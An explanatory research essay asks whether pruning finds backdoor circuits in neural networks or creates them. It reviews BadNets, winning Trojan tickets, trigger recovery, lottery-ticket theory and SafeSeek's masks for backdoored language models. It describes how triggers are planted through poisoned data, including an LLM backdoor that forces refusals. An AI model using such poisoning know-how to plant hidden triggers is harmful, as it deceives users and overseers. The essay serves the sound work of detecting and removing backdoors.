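# Whether Pruning Finds Backdoor Circuits or Manufactures Them

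## What does it mean to find a backdoor by pruning?

A backdoor in a neural network is a rule, learned or planted, that makes the network give a chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *Pruning* means deleting some of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Engineers mostly prune to get smaller networks that need less computation, but security researchers have also pruned backdoored networks to find the backdoor. They delete almost all the weights, see that the remaining network still responds to the trigger, and conclude that the remaining weights are the ones that implement the backdoor in the full network. This conclusion may be wrong, because choosing which weights to delete also shapes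 what a network does.

### A backdoor in a street-sign classifier

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognize American street signs. Some of the training photographs showed a stop sign with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and these were labeled "speed limit". Examples like these are *poisoned data*, and the label they teach, here "speed limit", is the *target class*. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, got working backdoors from data in which only 1% of the images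 carried the trigger, which in the smaller images was a patch of five by five pixels.

Two numbers describe such a network. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. *Clean accuracy* is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), uses the same two measures, with "benign" in place of "clean". Attack success rate means little alone, because a broken network that assigned every picture to the target class, such as "speed limit", would score 100%. Its clean accuracy would be at chance level, which is 10% in a task with ten equally common classes. When a high attack success rate accompanies chance-level clean accuracy, we therefore also need to measure how often the network assigns inputs *without* the trigger to the target class.

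Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer of their street-sign network that were active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. This kind of finding encourages the idea that a backdoor is located in particular neurons.

### Masks and subnetworks

The *dense network* is the full network before pruning. We write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input, θ (theta) is the list of all the weights, and f is the computation the architecture performs on x with those weights. A *mask*, m, is a list of zeros and ones as long as θ. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so m⊙θ keeps every weight whose mask entry is 1 and sets the others to zero. For example, if θ = (0.8, −0.1, 0.5, 0.02) and m = (1, 0, 1, 0), then m⊙θ = (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0). The *subnetwork*, f(x; m⊙θ), is the same architecture running with only the weights the mask keeps.

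A network with d weights has 2ᵈ possible masks. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this literature, has about 274,000 weights, so its number of possible masks is about 82,000 digits long. Researchers can't try them all, so they need a rule for choosing one, and these rules differ considerably in how much they depend on the task.

The simplest pruning method is *magnitude pruning*, which ranks the trained weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest. Deleting them all at once is usually called one-shot pruning. Accuracy tends to drop after pruning. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) describes the standard remedy, fine-tuning, which trains the surviving weights for a while longer, starting from their values at the end of the original training.

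Repeated pruning cuts more gently. It alternates deletion with retraining, and in one common version it also *rewinds*, which means that it resets the kept weights to values from early in training before training them again. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, give the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Train a fresh network for k steps and store its weights at that point.
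2. Train from the stored weights to the end of the normal schedule.
3. Delete the smallest of the remaining weights, typically 20% of them.
4. Reset the survivors to their stored values and go back to step 2, until few enough are left.

Ten rounds of pruning, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, leave about 11% of the original weights, and 34 rounds leave about one in two thousand. By then the remaining weights have been trained dozens of times, each time in a smaller network, and they no longer have the values they had in the trained dense network.

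This procedure comes from work on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the dense network's accuracy when trained alone from those same starting weights for no more steps. On handwritten digits, tickets with 21% of the weights reached their best performance 38% sooner than the full network, and tickets with 3.6% still performed about as well as it did. The same tickets did far worse when given new random starting weights.

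In those first experiments k was zero, so the weights were reset to their initial values. That failed on larger networks, and Frankle and colleagues had to rewind to a slightly later point, after which the random order of the training data no longer determined which solution the network would reach. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, point out that a subnetwork found this way is not at initialization and so is not a winning ticket in the original sense. They also found that networks with new random weights could train to roughly the dense network's accuracy when given a mask from their own variant of the method and the sign of each kept weight. The mask and signs together evidently carry a lot of information.

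Frankle and Carbin added a conjecture, which they labeled untested, that ordinary training works by finding and training a subset of well-initialized weights. People often confuse this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is about what a subnetwork can do when trained alone. Evidence for the hypothesis does not establish the conjecture, because the conjecture is about what happens inside the dense network. Similarly, showing that a pruned network responds to a trigger does not establish what happens inside the backdoored network it came from.

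A *learned mask* is instead chosen by training. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) freeze the weights and give each one an adjustable score that sets its probability of being kept, initially 90%. Gradient descent, the method of small error-reducing steps that normally trains weights, then adjusts the scores so that the subnetwork does well on a stated task. A penalty favors removing weights that the task doesn't need, and a cutoff at the end turns the scores into zeros and ones. They require zeros and ones because a fractional mask could also change the function by rescaling the weights. Although the weights stay fixed, the task guides every step of the search. In a search for a backdoor, the task could be to classify triggered images as the target class.

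Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, describe a search of this kind as finding an "existing subnetwork" in a language model. They wanted to replace the usual probe, a small classifier added on top of the model, because it may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model already encodes. A mask with hundreds of thousands of adjustable entries may also learn the task itself.

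### Three meanings of "in these weights"

Suppose a search returns a mask m and f(x; m⊙θ) responds to the trigger. Someone who then says "the backdoor is in these weights" might mean only that the weights produce the backdoor behavior when isolated (*sufficiency*). They might instead mean that the dense network responds to the trigger through these weights (*use*), or that the backdoor is in these weights and nowhere else (*exclusive location*).

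Running the subnetwork shows whether it is sufficient for the behavior, but not whether the dense network uses it or whether the behavior is located only there. Exclusive location requires at least *necessity*, meaning that the dense network loses the behavior when the subnetwork is removed. Csordás and colleagues test for this by inverting the mask, so that f(x; (1−m)⊙θ) runs on everything except the subnetwork. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, to do two separate additions. The mask for one addition gave 100% accuracy on that addition, while the inverted mask gave 2% on it and 100% on the other. In a feedforward network, the inverted mask still gave 20% accuracy on the addition that should have been removed, with wide variation between runs, so the mask had missed something that the network could use.

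The components a backdoor needs can also differ from the components it uses. Deleting a network's entire first layer would remove the backdoor along with everything else, but that wouldn't make the first layer the backdoor. A network with a spare route from trigger to target class can also keep responding to the trigger after losing the route it normally uses.

Repairing a network by pruning requires the backdoor to sit in components that do little else. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tries to separate the backdoor's components from those needed for ordinary accuracy, whereas *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors that survived pruning because the trigger ran through neurons that also did normal work. Detection, such as Chen and colleagues' reconstruction of an unknown trigger from a pruned network, requires a search that does not find backdoors in clean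 networks. Naming the weights behind a behavior is trustworthy only if the network actually uses those weights to produce it.

### From sufficiency to location in four premises

Chen and colleagues call their most heavily pruned finds *winning Trojan tickets*, very sparse subnetworks with a high attack success rate and chance-level clean accuracy. Such a subnetwork invites the step from "these weights suffice" to "this is where the backdoor is". Spelled out, the step needs four premises:

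1. The kept weights are the dense network's own, unchanged.
2. The search could not have produced the behavior in a network that lacked it.
3. Deleting the other weights leaves the kept ones working as before.
4. Removing the subnetwork removes the backdoor, and no different subnetwork serves as well.

The argument starts from the fact that the subnetwork responds to the trigger. Its weights were copied unchanged from the dense network and the search cannot create the response, so the response must come from something the dense network learned. If the kept weights also work in the dense network as they do alone, then the dense network performs the same computation when the trigger appears, which means it uses the subnetwork. Concluding that the backdoor is located only in the subnetwork requires both halves of the last premise.

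Any of these can fail while the others hold. If the search retrains the network, the weights are no longer the originals. A learned mask leaves every weight unchanged, but the search may have assembled the response from parts that had nothing to do with the trigger. The *supermask*, a mask that makes an untrained, randomly weighted network perform a task well above chance, makes this a real possibility. Even if the dense network does use the subnetwork, another one that shares few of its weights might have passed the same test.

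### Present in the network, or present once pruned

The premise about deletion is the least intuitive of the four, because the remaining weights seem unaffected. A made-up neuron shows how deleting a weight can create a trigger detector that the dense network didn't have. The neuron adds up its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. Two bright pixels of the trigger, each with the value 1, feed into it through weights of +3 and −3. In the dense network, the sum is zero whenever the trigger appears, so the neuron stays off. Deleting the −3 weight makes the sum 3, so the neuron now switches on for the trigger even though the +3 weight hasn't changed.

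Writers on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI safety readership, have discussed this problem for lottery tickets. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an explanatory post, notes that a network can contain a subnetwork that would do well alone even though no neuron in the full network expresses that subnetwork's output. Each neuron's output combines the outputs of all the subnetworks that include it, and there are generally exponentially many of those. In the discussion of *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, johnswentworth (2021) points out that researchers had found image-recognizing subcircuits in untrained networks, but that these subcircuits recognize images only after the rest of the network is removed. Before then, none of their neurons responds specifically to dogs, for example. On this account, pruning does a good part of the optimization.

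The same thread gives an extreme case, a network in which every pair of nodes has many parallel connections, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping the right connections can give any total weight between two nodes (8, 2 and 1 give 11), so a suitable mask can turn this network into any circuit with the same number of nodes. It would be odd to say that all those circuits were already in the network.

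Two commenters in the thread disputed parts of this. abramdemski replied that "contains" can reasonably mean "contains under pruning", and asked why the test should look for a single neuron when a weighted combination of several could carry the signal just as well. Vaniver thought the correction was oversold because each connection belongs to many subcircuits, good and bad, and training can strengthen it for its role in the good ones. The point about combinations seems right, and johnswentworth largely conceded it. One should therefore look for weighted combinations of neurons in the dense network as well as single neurons, though the isolated subnetwork's output may not be present in either form.

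That discussion was about networks before training. A backdoored network, by contrast, has learned the trigger, so something in it must turn the trigger into the target class. Whether the pruned network does this in the same way is an open question. A mask could keep weights that produce the target class through a different mechanism from the one the dense network uses, and the two networks could still have identical attack success rates.

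## What did the winning Trojan ticket experiments show?

Chen and colleagues wanted to detect backdoors without clean data. An earlier defense had pruned backdoored networks and then fine-tuned them on clean images. Chen's group objected that defenders often have no clean images, and that fine-tuning made it unclear whether the pruning or the clean images had weakened the backdoor. So they pruned using only the suspect training data, and tracked clean accuracy and attack success rate as the network shrank.

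### The networks and the pruning procedure

The 2022 experiments used four image classifier designs (ResNet-20, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100) and three main datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs 32 pixels wide, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs in 9 classes.

The basic attack added a trigger to 1% of the training images and gave them the label of the target class. The trigger was a gray or colored patch, 5×5 pixels on CIFAR and 64×64 on Restricted ImageNet. Chen and colleagues also tried a *clean-label attack*, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. This attack altered only images of the target class, but it altered all of them, which is much more than 1% of the training set. The alterations made the images' ordinary features less useful, so that the network would come to rely on the trigger.

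Chen and colleagues pruned the network using the lottery ticket procedure with rewinding. Each round deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the survivors to their values at epoch 3 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and retrained them on the poisoned data, so every round trained the network on the triggered images again. Lottery ticket researchers normally reset the weights after the last deletion too, because they want to know how well the sparse network can learn. Chen and colleagues skipped that last reset and kept the trained values, to preserve whatever the network had learned about the trigger. Each round produces a pruned network, m⊙θ, which they call a *Trojan ticket*, where θ is the weights at the end of that round's training, not those of the original dense network.

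### What happened as the network shrank

Clean accuracy and attack success rate both held up until about 90% of the weights were gone, which takes roughly ten rounds. With much heavier pruning, clean accuracy fell to near chance while the attack success rate stayed high. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with the colored patch, a ticket with about 0.05% of the weights (around 140 of roughly 274,000) had an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, where guessing would give 10%. With the gray patch, the corresponding ticket appeared after more than 99.97% of the weights were gone, which leaves about 80 at most. ResNets have shortcut connections that carry signals past groups of layers, which probably helps explain how so few weights can still link the image to the answer.

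Extreme sparsity did not guarantee this result. Chen and colleagues also found tickets that did badly on both measures and less heavily pruned tickets that did well on both. The winning Trojan ticket is the extremely sparse ticket with the highest attack success rate.

The two headline numbers don't measure how often the ticket assigns ordinary images to the target class. With a clean accuracy of 11.38%, it could assign up to 98.6% of ordinary test images to that class, if it classified all the images that belong there correctly (10% of the test set) and correct answers on other classes made up the remaining 1.38%. The same accuracy is possible for a network that hardly ever predicts the target class unless the trigger is there, and only in that case would the ticket be a trigger detector in any interesting sense.

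### Choosing the ticket without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success rate and needs another way to choose among dozens of tickets. Chen and colleagues propose a number they call the *Trojan score*. For each ticket, they train a copy for k more steps on the same poisoned data, keeping the mask fixed. They then blend the weights of the ticket and the copy in varying proportions and measure the error of each blend. Frankle and colleagues had used this test of *linear mode connectivity* on lottery tickets. If two networks are essentially the same solution, their blends should perform about as well as the networks themselves.

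Write E(φ) for the error of a network φ on the training data, and θ⁽ᵏ⁾ for the weights after the k extra steps. The Trojan score is

S = max E(α·(m⊙θ) + (1−α)·(m⊙θ⁽ᵏ⁾)) − ½·[E(m⊙θ) + E(m⊙θ⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where the maximum runs over all α between 0 and 1. The first term is the error of the worst blend, and the second is the average error of the ticket and its copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ticket's error is 90% and the copy's is 70%, an average of 80%. If the worst blend has an error of 95%, the score S is 15 percentage points. If no blend does worse than the ticket, S is still 10 points, because the two unblended networks (α = 0 and α = 1) count as blends. S can therefore never be less than half the difference between their errors. A high score can mean that there is a real barrier between the two networks, or just that a few steps of training changed the error a lot.

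Chen and colleagues expect a score near zero when there is no backdoor, because the ticket, the copy and all the blends should then have about the same error. If there is a backdoor, they expect the extra training to change the ticket's behavior sharply. In support, they report that winning tickets tend to sit in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the error steeply. They used k = 10, and repeated runs suggested that seven or more steps were enough to pick out the winning ticket.

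When they plotted the score along the pruning path, it peaked at the ticket with the highest attack success rate in the extreme range. This is an experimental finding that the formula doesn't guarantee. In the patch attacks, triggered images make up 1% of the training data, so they can change E by at most one percentage point. Any large score therefore has to come mostly from errors on ordinary images. Selecting by score sometimes gave the wrong ticket, in both clean and backdoored networks.

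Computing the score requires the training data, but no clean images or knowledge of the trigger. The pruning procedure also requires weights from early in training. The method therefore suits someone who has trained a network on data from a doubtful source better than someone who has downloaded a finished network.

### Recovering the trigger from the ticket

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the ticket was a better place than the dense network to look for the trigger itself. For this they used an existing kind of search, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a network's responses. It considers each class t in turn and looks for a small patch that makes the network answer t. Applying a patch to an image x gives

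x′ = (1−z)⊙x + z⊙δ,

where δ holds the patch's colors and z marks the pixels that it covers. (This z is a mask over pixels, unlike m, which is a mask over weights.) The search adjusts z and δ to make the following as small as possible:

average over x of ℓ(x′; φ, t) + γ·h(z, δ).

The loss ℓ is low when the network φ assigns the patched image to class t. The term h favors small, smooth patches, and γ sets its weight relative to ℓ. During the search, z can take values between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust it.

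For almost any class, some patch will make the model predict it. A backdoor should make an unusually small patch sufficient for the target class, so the search selects the class with the smallest patch, and an outlier test then checks whether that patch is small enough to be suspicious. For the base images x, Chen and colleagues mainly used 100 images of random noise instead of photographs, which is why they describe the recovery as "free".

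To test a recovered patch, the researchers first trimmed it to the size of the true trigger, which a real defender would not know. They then stamped it on real test images and measured how many the network assigned to the class the search had named. The results with noise images were as follows:

| Network and data | Trigger | Patch from dense network | Patch from winning ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
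| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Colored patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Gray patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Clean-label attack | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Colored patch | 13.0% (wrong class) | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | Colored patch | 13.7% | 66.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Colored patch | 33.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Colored patch | 13.8% | 98.7% |
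| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet | Colored patch | 9.8% (wrong class) | 98.7% |

In every row, the search found a better patch with the ticket than with the dense network, and it always identified the right class with the ticket. In the first row, the patch size (the sum of the entries of z) was 78.7 for the dense network and 29.8 for the ticket. The true trigger covers 25 pixels, so the ticket's patch was close to the right size even before trimming.

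The comparison looks less one-sided on Restricted ImageNet. When Chen and colleagues gave the search the true target class, the patch from the dense network scored 97.7%, almost the same as the patch from the ticket. But that patch had a size of 1,179, while the patch for a different class had a size of 13.9, so choosing the smallest patch led to the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with the clean-label attack, the search on the dense network identified the right class but produced a patch that hardly worked.

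When ten clean photographs replaced the noise images, the score of the dense network's patch for the colored trigger rose from 48.0% to 77.2%, while the ticket's stayed above 99%. Lighter pruning gave mixed results. With noise images and the colored trigger on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 ticket that still had high clean accuracy led the search to the wrong class, and the resulting patch scored 8.6%. On CIFAR-100, the patch from a ticket of the same kind scored 83.3%, compared with 13.8% for the dense network and 98.7% for the winning ticket.

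The authors ran the same comparison on three further datasets. With handwritten digits, both networks gave patches that scored 100%. With German traffic signs, the dense network's patch scored 54.0% and the ticket's scored 98.9%. On a face dataset with 1,283 classes, the search picked the wrong class from the dense network and the right one from the ticket, whose patch scored 67.0%. They also tried WaNet, an attack that subtly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch, and got 40.1% from the dense network and 96.7% from the ticket. For that test they switched off the random noise that WaNet normally adds during training. With the noise on, recovery failed for both networks.

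It is unclear which network these percentages describe, because the paper does not specify whether the researchers tested the ticket's patch on the ticket or on the dense network. In the instructions for Chen and colleagues' published code, the recovery script takes a single model file, which suggests but doesn't prove that they tested each patch on the network it came from. If they did, 99.6% and 48.0% are results for two different networks, and the 99.6% means only that the patch fools a network of about 140 weights. That would be easy if the ticket already tended to predict the target class, which would also make the patch for that class small. Testing the ticket's patch on the dense network would be more informative.

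### How Chen and colleagues interpret the results

Chen and colleagues conclude that a network's backdoor features survive pruning much better than the features it uses for ordinary classification. On their account, pruning removes ordinary abilities first, and at the right point it leaves a subnetwork with nearly all of the backdoor and almost nothing else. They describe this subnetwork as "already isolated" and the trigger as embedded in it. They also hold that the sparse pattern of surviving connections encodes most of the backdoor's effect.

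A result like this is reasonable to expect because telling cats from trucks in any pose requires many features, whereas the backdoor only has to link one fixed pattern to one class. A network could plausibly do that with a few large weights, which magnitude pruning deletes last. The results also held across four architectures, several datasets, different kinds of trigger and, for the colored patch, two positions in the image.

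The paper also has a practical aim that doesn't depend on this interpretation. If pruning a backdoored network lets a defender recover the target class and a working trigger, then pruning is useful for detection, whether or not the dense network used those 140 weights in the same way.

### Later work, 2023 to 2026

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the winning Trojan ticket. The closest is *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), which isn't fully independent because Sijia Liu is an author of both it and the Trojan ticket paper. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained network, and one of the paper's test cases was removing the influence of poisoned images. Jia, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, then pruned it by magnitude in one shot, without rewinding.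 Attack success rate stayed at 100% at every sparsity level they tested, and clean accuracy barely changed.

This agrees with the early part of the 2022 curve, where both measures stay high, but it doesn't test the later part. Because clean accuracy also stayed high, none of these pruned networks separates the backdoor from the rest of what the network learned.

Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned the pruned networks on the training data without the poisoned images. This lowered the attack success rate with little loss of clean accuracy, and it worked best at around 90% sparsity. So a backdoor can remain after most weights are deleted and still be fairly easy to remove by fine-tuning.

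They also compared pruning methods by how well a network could afterwards forget a set of ordinary training images, and the result bears on the pruning procedure in *Quarantine*. One-shot pruning made forgetting easier, but with repeated rounds of pruning and retraining, forgetting got worse as the network got sparser. They attribute this to the repeated procedure's heavy dependence on the training data, including the images the network is supposed to forget. If the same is true of triggered images, then a ticket from dozens of rounds is strongly shaped by the poisoned data, and some of that influence could come from the retraining.

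The most relevant recent result concerns language models and uses a different search. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion weights each. One backdoor made the model refuse any request that began with a certain nonsense phrase. With the weights then frozen, the search used 100 examples to learn two masks together, which switch whole neurons on or off rather than single weights. It trained one mask to keep the model's normal behavior and remove the backdoor, and the other to keep a small circuit that performs only the backdoor. The search therefore used the trigger directly, whereas the pruning in *Quarantine* never singled out the triggered images.

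Both masks did what the search trained them to do. In the Llama model, the first mask removed 0.42% of the neurons. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on requests like those used in the search, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. Accuracy on a set of math problems went from 72.5% to 72.0%. The circuit kept by the second mask responded to the trigger 100% of the time in both models. It also gave the backdoor response to almost no inputs without the trigger, which the winning Trojan ticket's two headline numbers don't measure.

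Yu and colleagues report figures suggesting that the neurons the first mask removes are mostly different from the circuit the second mask keeps, although they treat the two as the same. In Llama, the circuit contains about 1.7% of the model's neurons, four times as many as the first mask removes. The overlap between this circuit and the cleaned model is also about 1.7% of the neurons, so nearly the whole circuit remains in a model that no longer responds to the trigger. In Qwen, the circuit contains about 6.8% of the neurons, and almost all of them remain in the cleaned model. A set of neurons can apparently produce the backdoor behavior by itself yet include few of the neurons whose removal stops it.

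## Can a mask alone give a network a new ability?

The argument for location depends on the premise that the search could not have produced the behavior in a network that lacked it. Researchers can test this premise on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing and performs at chance, so if deleting some of its weights makes it good at a task, the ability comes from the choice of which weights to delete. Researchers have run this test many times since 2019, and a well-chosen mask can give a random network abilities that rival those of a trained one. The premise is therefore false as a general rule, though it is harder to say whether it could still hold for something as small as a winning Trojan ticket.

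### Masks taken from a training run

In an early experiment, reported in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) started with a random network of about 266,000 weights, which scored about 10% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained the network, used the trained values to decide which weights to keep, and applied the resulting mask of zeros and ones to the original random weights with no further training. Accuracy rose to nearly 40% when the mask kept the weights that had ended up largest, and to about 80% when it kept those that had ended up large and still had their original sign. The second rule also reached 24% on CIFAR-10. Random masks left the network at chance, so the improvement came from information about the training run that was carried only by the mask.

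The sizes of the random weights mattered little. When the researchers kept each weight's sign but gave all the weights in a layer the same size, accuracy rose to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10.

Zhou and colleagues sum up their explanation as "masking is training". The lottery ticket procedure sets deleted weights to zero and keeps them there. To test whether zero mattered, they froze the deleted weights at their random starting values instead, and the networks generally did worse. They hypothesized that magnitude pruning mostly deletes weights that training was already shrinking. For example, if training shrinks a weight from 0.30 to 0.04, deleting it sets it to 0, which is close to its trained value. It stays there even if all the kept weights are then reset to their starting values.

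To test this, they froze each deleted weight at zero if it had shrunk during training and at its starting value if it had grown. These networks matched the original procedure at low pruning rates and beat it at high ones. Zeroing the same number of deleted weights at random worked significantly worse, and so did zeroing the ones that had grown. A mask is therefore a crude weight update. It can only leave a weight alone or set it to zero, but across hundreds of thousands of weights that is enough to reproduce a good part of what training does.

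In small networks that learn logical formulas, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) traces the effect to features that the random weights encode before training. On that account, a mask selects from features that are already present by chance, though the unmasked network can't do the task.

Zhou and colleagues then learned a mask for the frozen random weights. They trained a probability of keeping each weight and sampled a new mask from those probabilities at every step. The resulting supermasks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the kept weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones raised the best results to 97.8% and 76.3%. Ordinary training of the same networks gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

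### The edge-popup algorithm

Sampling a new mask at every step makes the search noisy, because in a large network the same subnetwork almost never comes up twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the sampling with a ranking. Their algorithm, *edge-popup*, works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random value and freeze it. Give every weight a score as well, which will change.
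2. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores are in the top k%, and treat the others as zero.
3. Run a batch of training images through this subnetwork and measure the error.
4. Adjust the score of every weight, including those currently left out, according to whether its connection would help reduce the error.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new scores.

The fourth step is the important one. Consider a connection from neuron u to neuron v, with weight w and score s. Let Z be the output of u, I the total input to v, and L the error. The update is

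s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z,

where α is the step size and ∂L/∂I is how fast the error changes as the input to v increases. If ∂L/∂I is −0.5, v should receive more input. With w = 0.4, Z = 1 and α = 0.1, the connection would supply some of that input, so its score rises by 0.02. A connection with w = −0.4 would push v the wrong way, so its score falls by the same amount. A connection that keeps being useful eventually climbs back, or "pops up", into the subnetwork.

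The scores have no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the ranking, and therefore the error, unchanged. Edge-popup therefore ignores the ranking step when it computes gradients, a standard approximation called the straight-through estimator. Ramanujan and colleagues showed that swapping one connection for another under this rule lowers the error on the current batch if the error varies smoothly enough.

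On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, edge-popup kept 30% of the weights in a random Wide ResNet-50, and the resulting subnetwork classified 73.3% of the images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights (21.8 million versus 20.6 million), also scored 73.3%. The subnetwork's random weights all had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign. With random weights drawn from a bell curve, the result was 67.95%. Training the whole Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%, so the mask didn't quite make up for the lack of learned weights at this scale.

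Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how many masks the search can choose from. On CIFAR-10, it was best when edge-popup kept between 30% and 70% of the weights and worst toward either extreme. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights stay. Accuracy also improved when they widened the network while holding the number of kept weights fixed, which gave the search more subnetworks of the same size to choose from.

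### Why random networks contain good subnetworks

These experiments led to the *strong lottery ticket hypothesis*, the conjecture that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. The ordinary lottery ticket hypothesis is only that a random network contains a subnetwork that trains well.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved a version of the strong lottery ticket hypothesis in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The target can be any network with l fully connected layers and weights that are not too large, in which each neuron outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The random network has 2l layers, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask makes its output match the target's to within ε on every input up to a fixed size. The required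 width is polynomial in the number of inputs, the target's width and depth, and 1/ε. The number of weights the subnetwork needs is within a constant factor of the number in the target.

For a target network with width d and l layers, the random network has to be wider by a polynomial factor of about d⁴l², which is 2.5 billion for a width of 100 and five layers. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) reduced this factor to about log(dl), or around 6 in the same example, by using a different way to imitate a single weight. Both figures leave out constants and the dependence on ε and δ.

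Suppose the target weight is 0.39, and five parallel connections in the random network have weights 0.81, −0.56, 0.34, −0.27 and 0.13. Malach and colleagues look for one random weight close to the target. The closest is 0.34, which is off by 0.05. Pensia and colleagues keep several connections and use the sum of their weights. Keeping the first, second and fifth connections and deleting the other two gives 0.81 − 0.56 + 0.13 = 0.38, which is off by only 0.01.

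Finding a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total is called the *subset-sum problem*. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so ten numbers have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million. Here the numbers are the random weights of the connections, and the smallest achievable error shrinks roughly exponentially as connections are added. The number of connections needed for an error of ε therefore grows only with log(1/ε), whereas getting one random weight within ε of the target takes about 1/ε attempts.

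A real network also has neurons that cut off negative values, so the proof splits the signal wx into its positive and negative parts, sends them through separate hidden neurons, and recombines them. This takes two random layers for each layer of the target, which is why the random network has to be twice as deep. Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithmic factor is close to the best possible for networks of constant depth.

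Their theorem also covers backdoored networks, although they don't discuss this. With high probability, a single random network can imitate every target network of a given shape, each through a different mask. So the same random weights contain a subnetwork that responds to a yellow square, another that responds to a blue one, and a third that classifies signs correctly and has no backdoor. Finding a subnetwork with a certain backdoor therefore isn't enough to show that the full network ever learned that backdoor.

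Even if a suitable mask exists, it may be hard to find. Malach and colleagues showed, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible distribution of data. The same is true of finding the best weights, but training still works well in practice.

They also found that deleting whole neurons is less powerful than deleting single weights. In random networks with one hidden layer, choosing which neurons to keep is about as powerful as training only the output layer, and it can't efficiently approximate even a single arbitrary neuron. This is mildly reassuring about SafeSeek, the 2026 language model study that searched over neurons, but the theorem is about shallow random networks, and SafeSeek's models were deep and trained.

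### Later extensions, 2022 to 2026

Burkholz extended the theory in 2022 to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and to residual networks, such as the ResNets in the Trojan ticket experiments. Later work covers finite-precision weights, transformers (the design behind current language models) and very sparse subnetworks.

Computers store weights with limited precision, which can allow pruning to reproduce a target network exactly. Kumar and Natale (2025), in *Quantization vs Pruning*, considered weights restricted to evenly spaced values, such as whole numbers. A subset of 5, −3, 2 and 7, for example, adds up to a target of 4 exactly (5 − 3 + 2). They proved that exact reproduction is possible with a width that grows with the number of bits per weight, and that no construction of the same kind can reduce this width by more than a constant factor. Kumar, Bucarelli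 and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, covered exact and approximate imitation in one theorem and gave a much smaller bound on the probability that no suitable mask exists.

In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved that for any target attention layer, a random attention layer with the same input size contains a subnetwork that imitates it. An attention layer compares pieces of text using the product of two weight matrices. The proof treats the target's product as a single matrix and imitates it with two pruned random matrices, so it needs no extra layers. The full theorem applies to transformers without normalization layers, but most practical models have them. In a small synthetic test, the error fell by about half for every 12 additional hidden dimensions.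 Otsuka and colleagues also ran edge-popup on random versions of GPT-2, an early language model, using text from Wikipedia. After they enlarged some of the random weights by a factor of about 2.8, as their theory suggested, the masked models approached the performance of trained ones.

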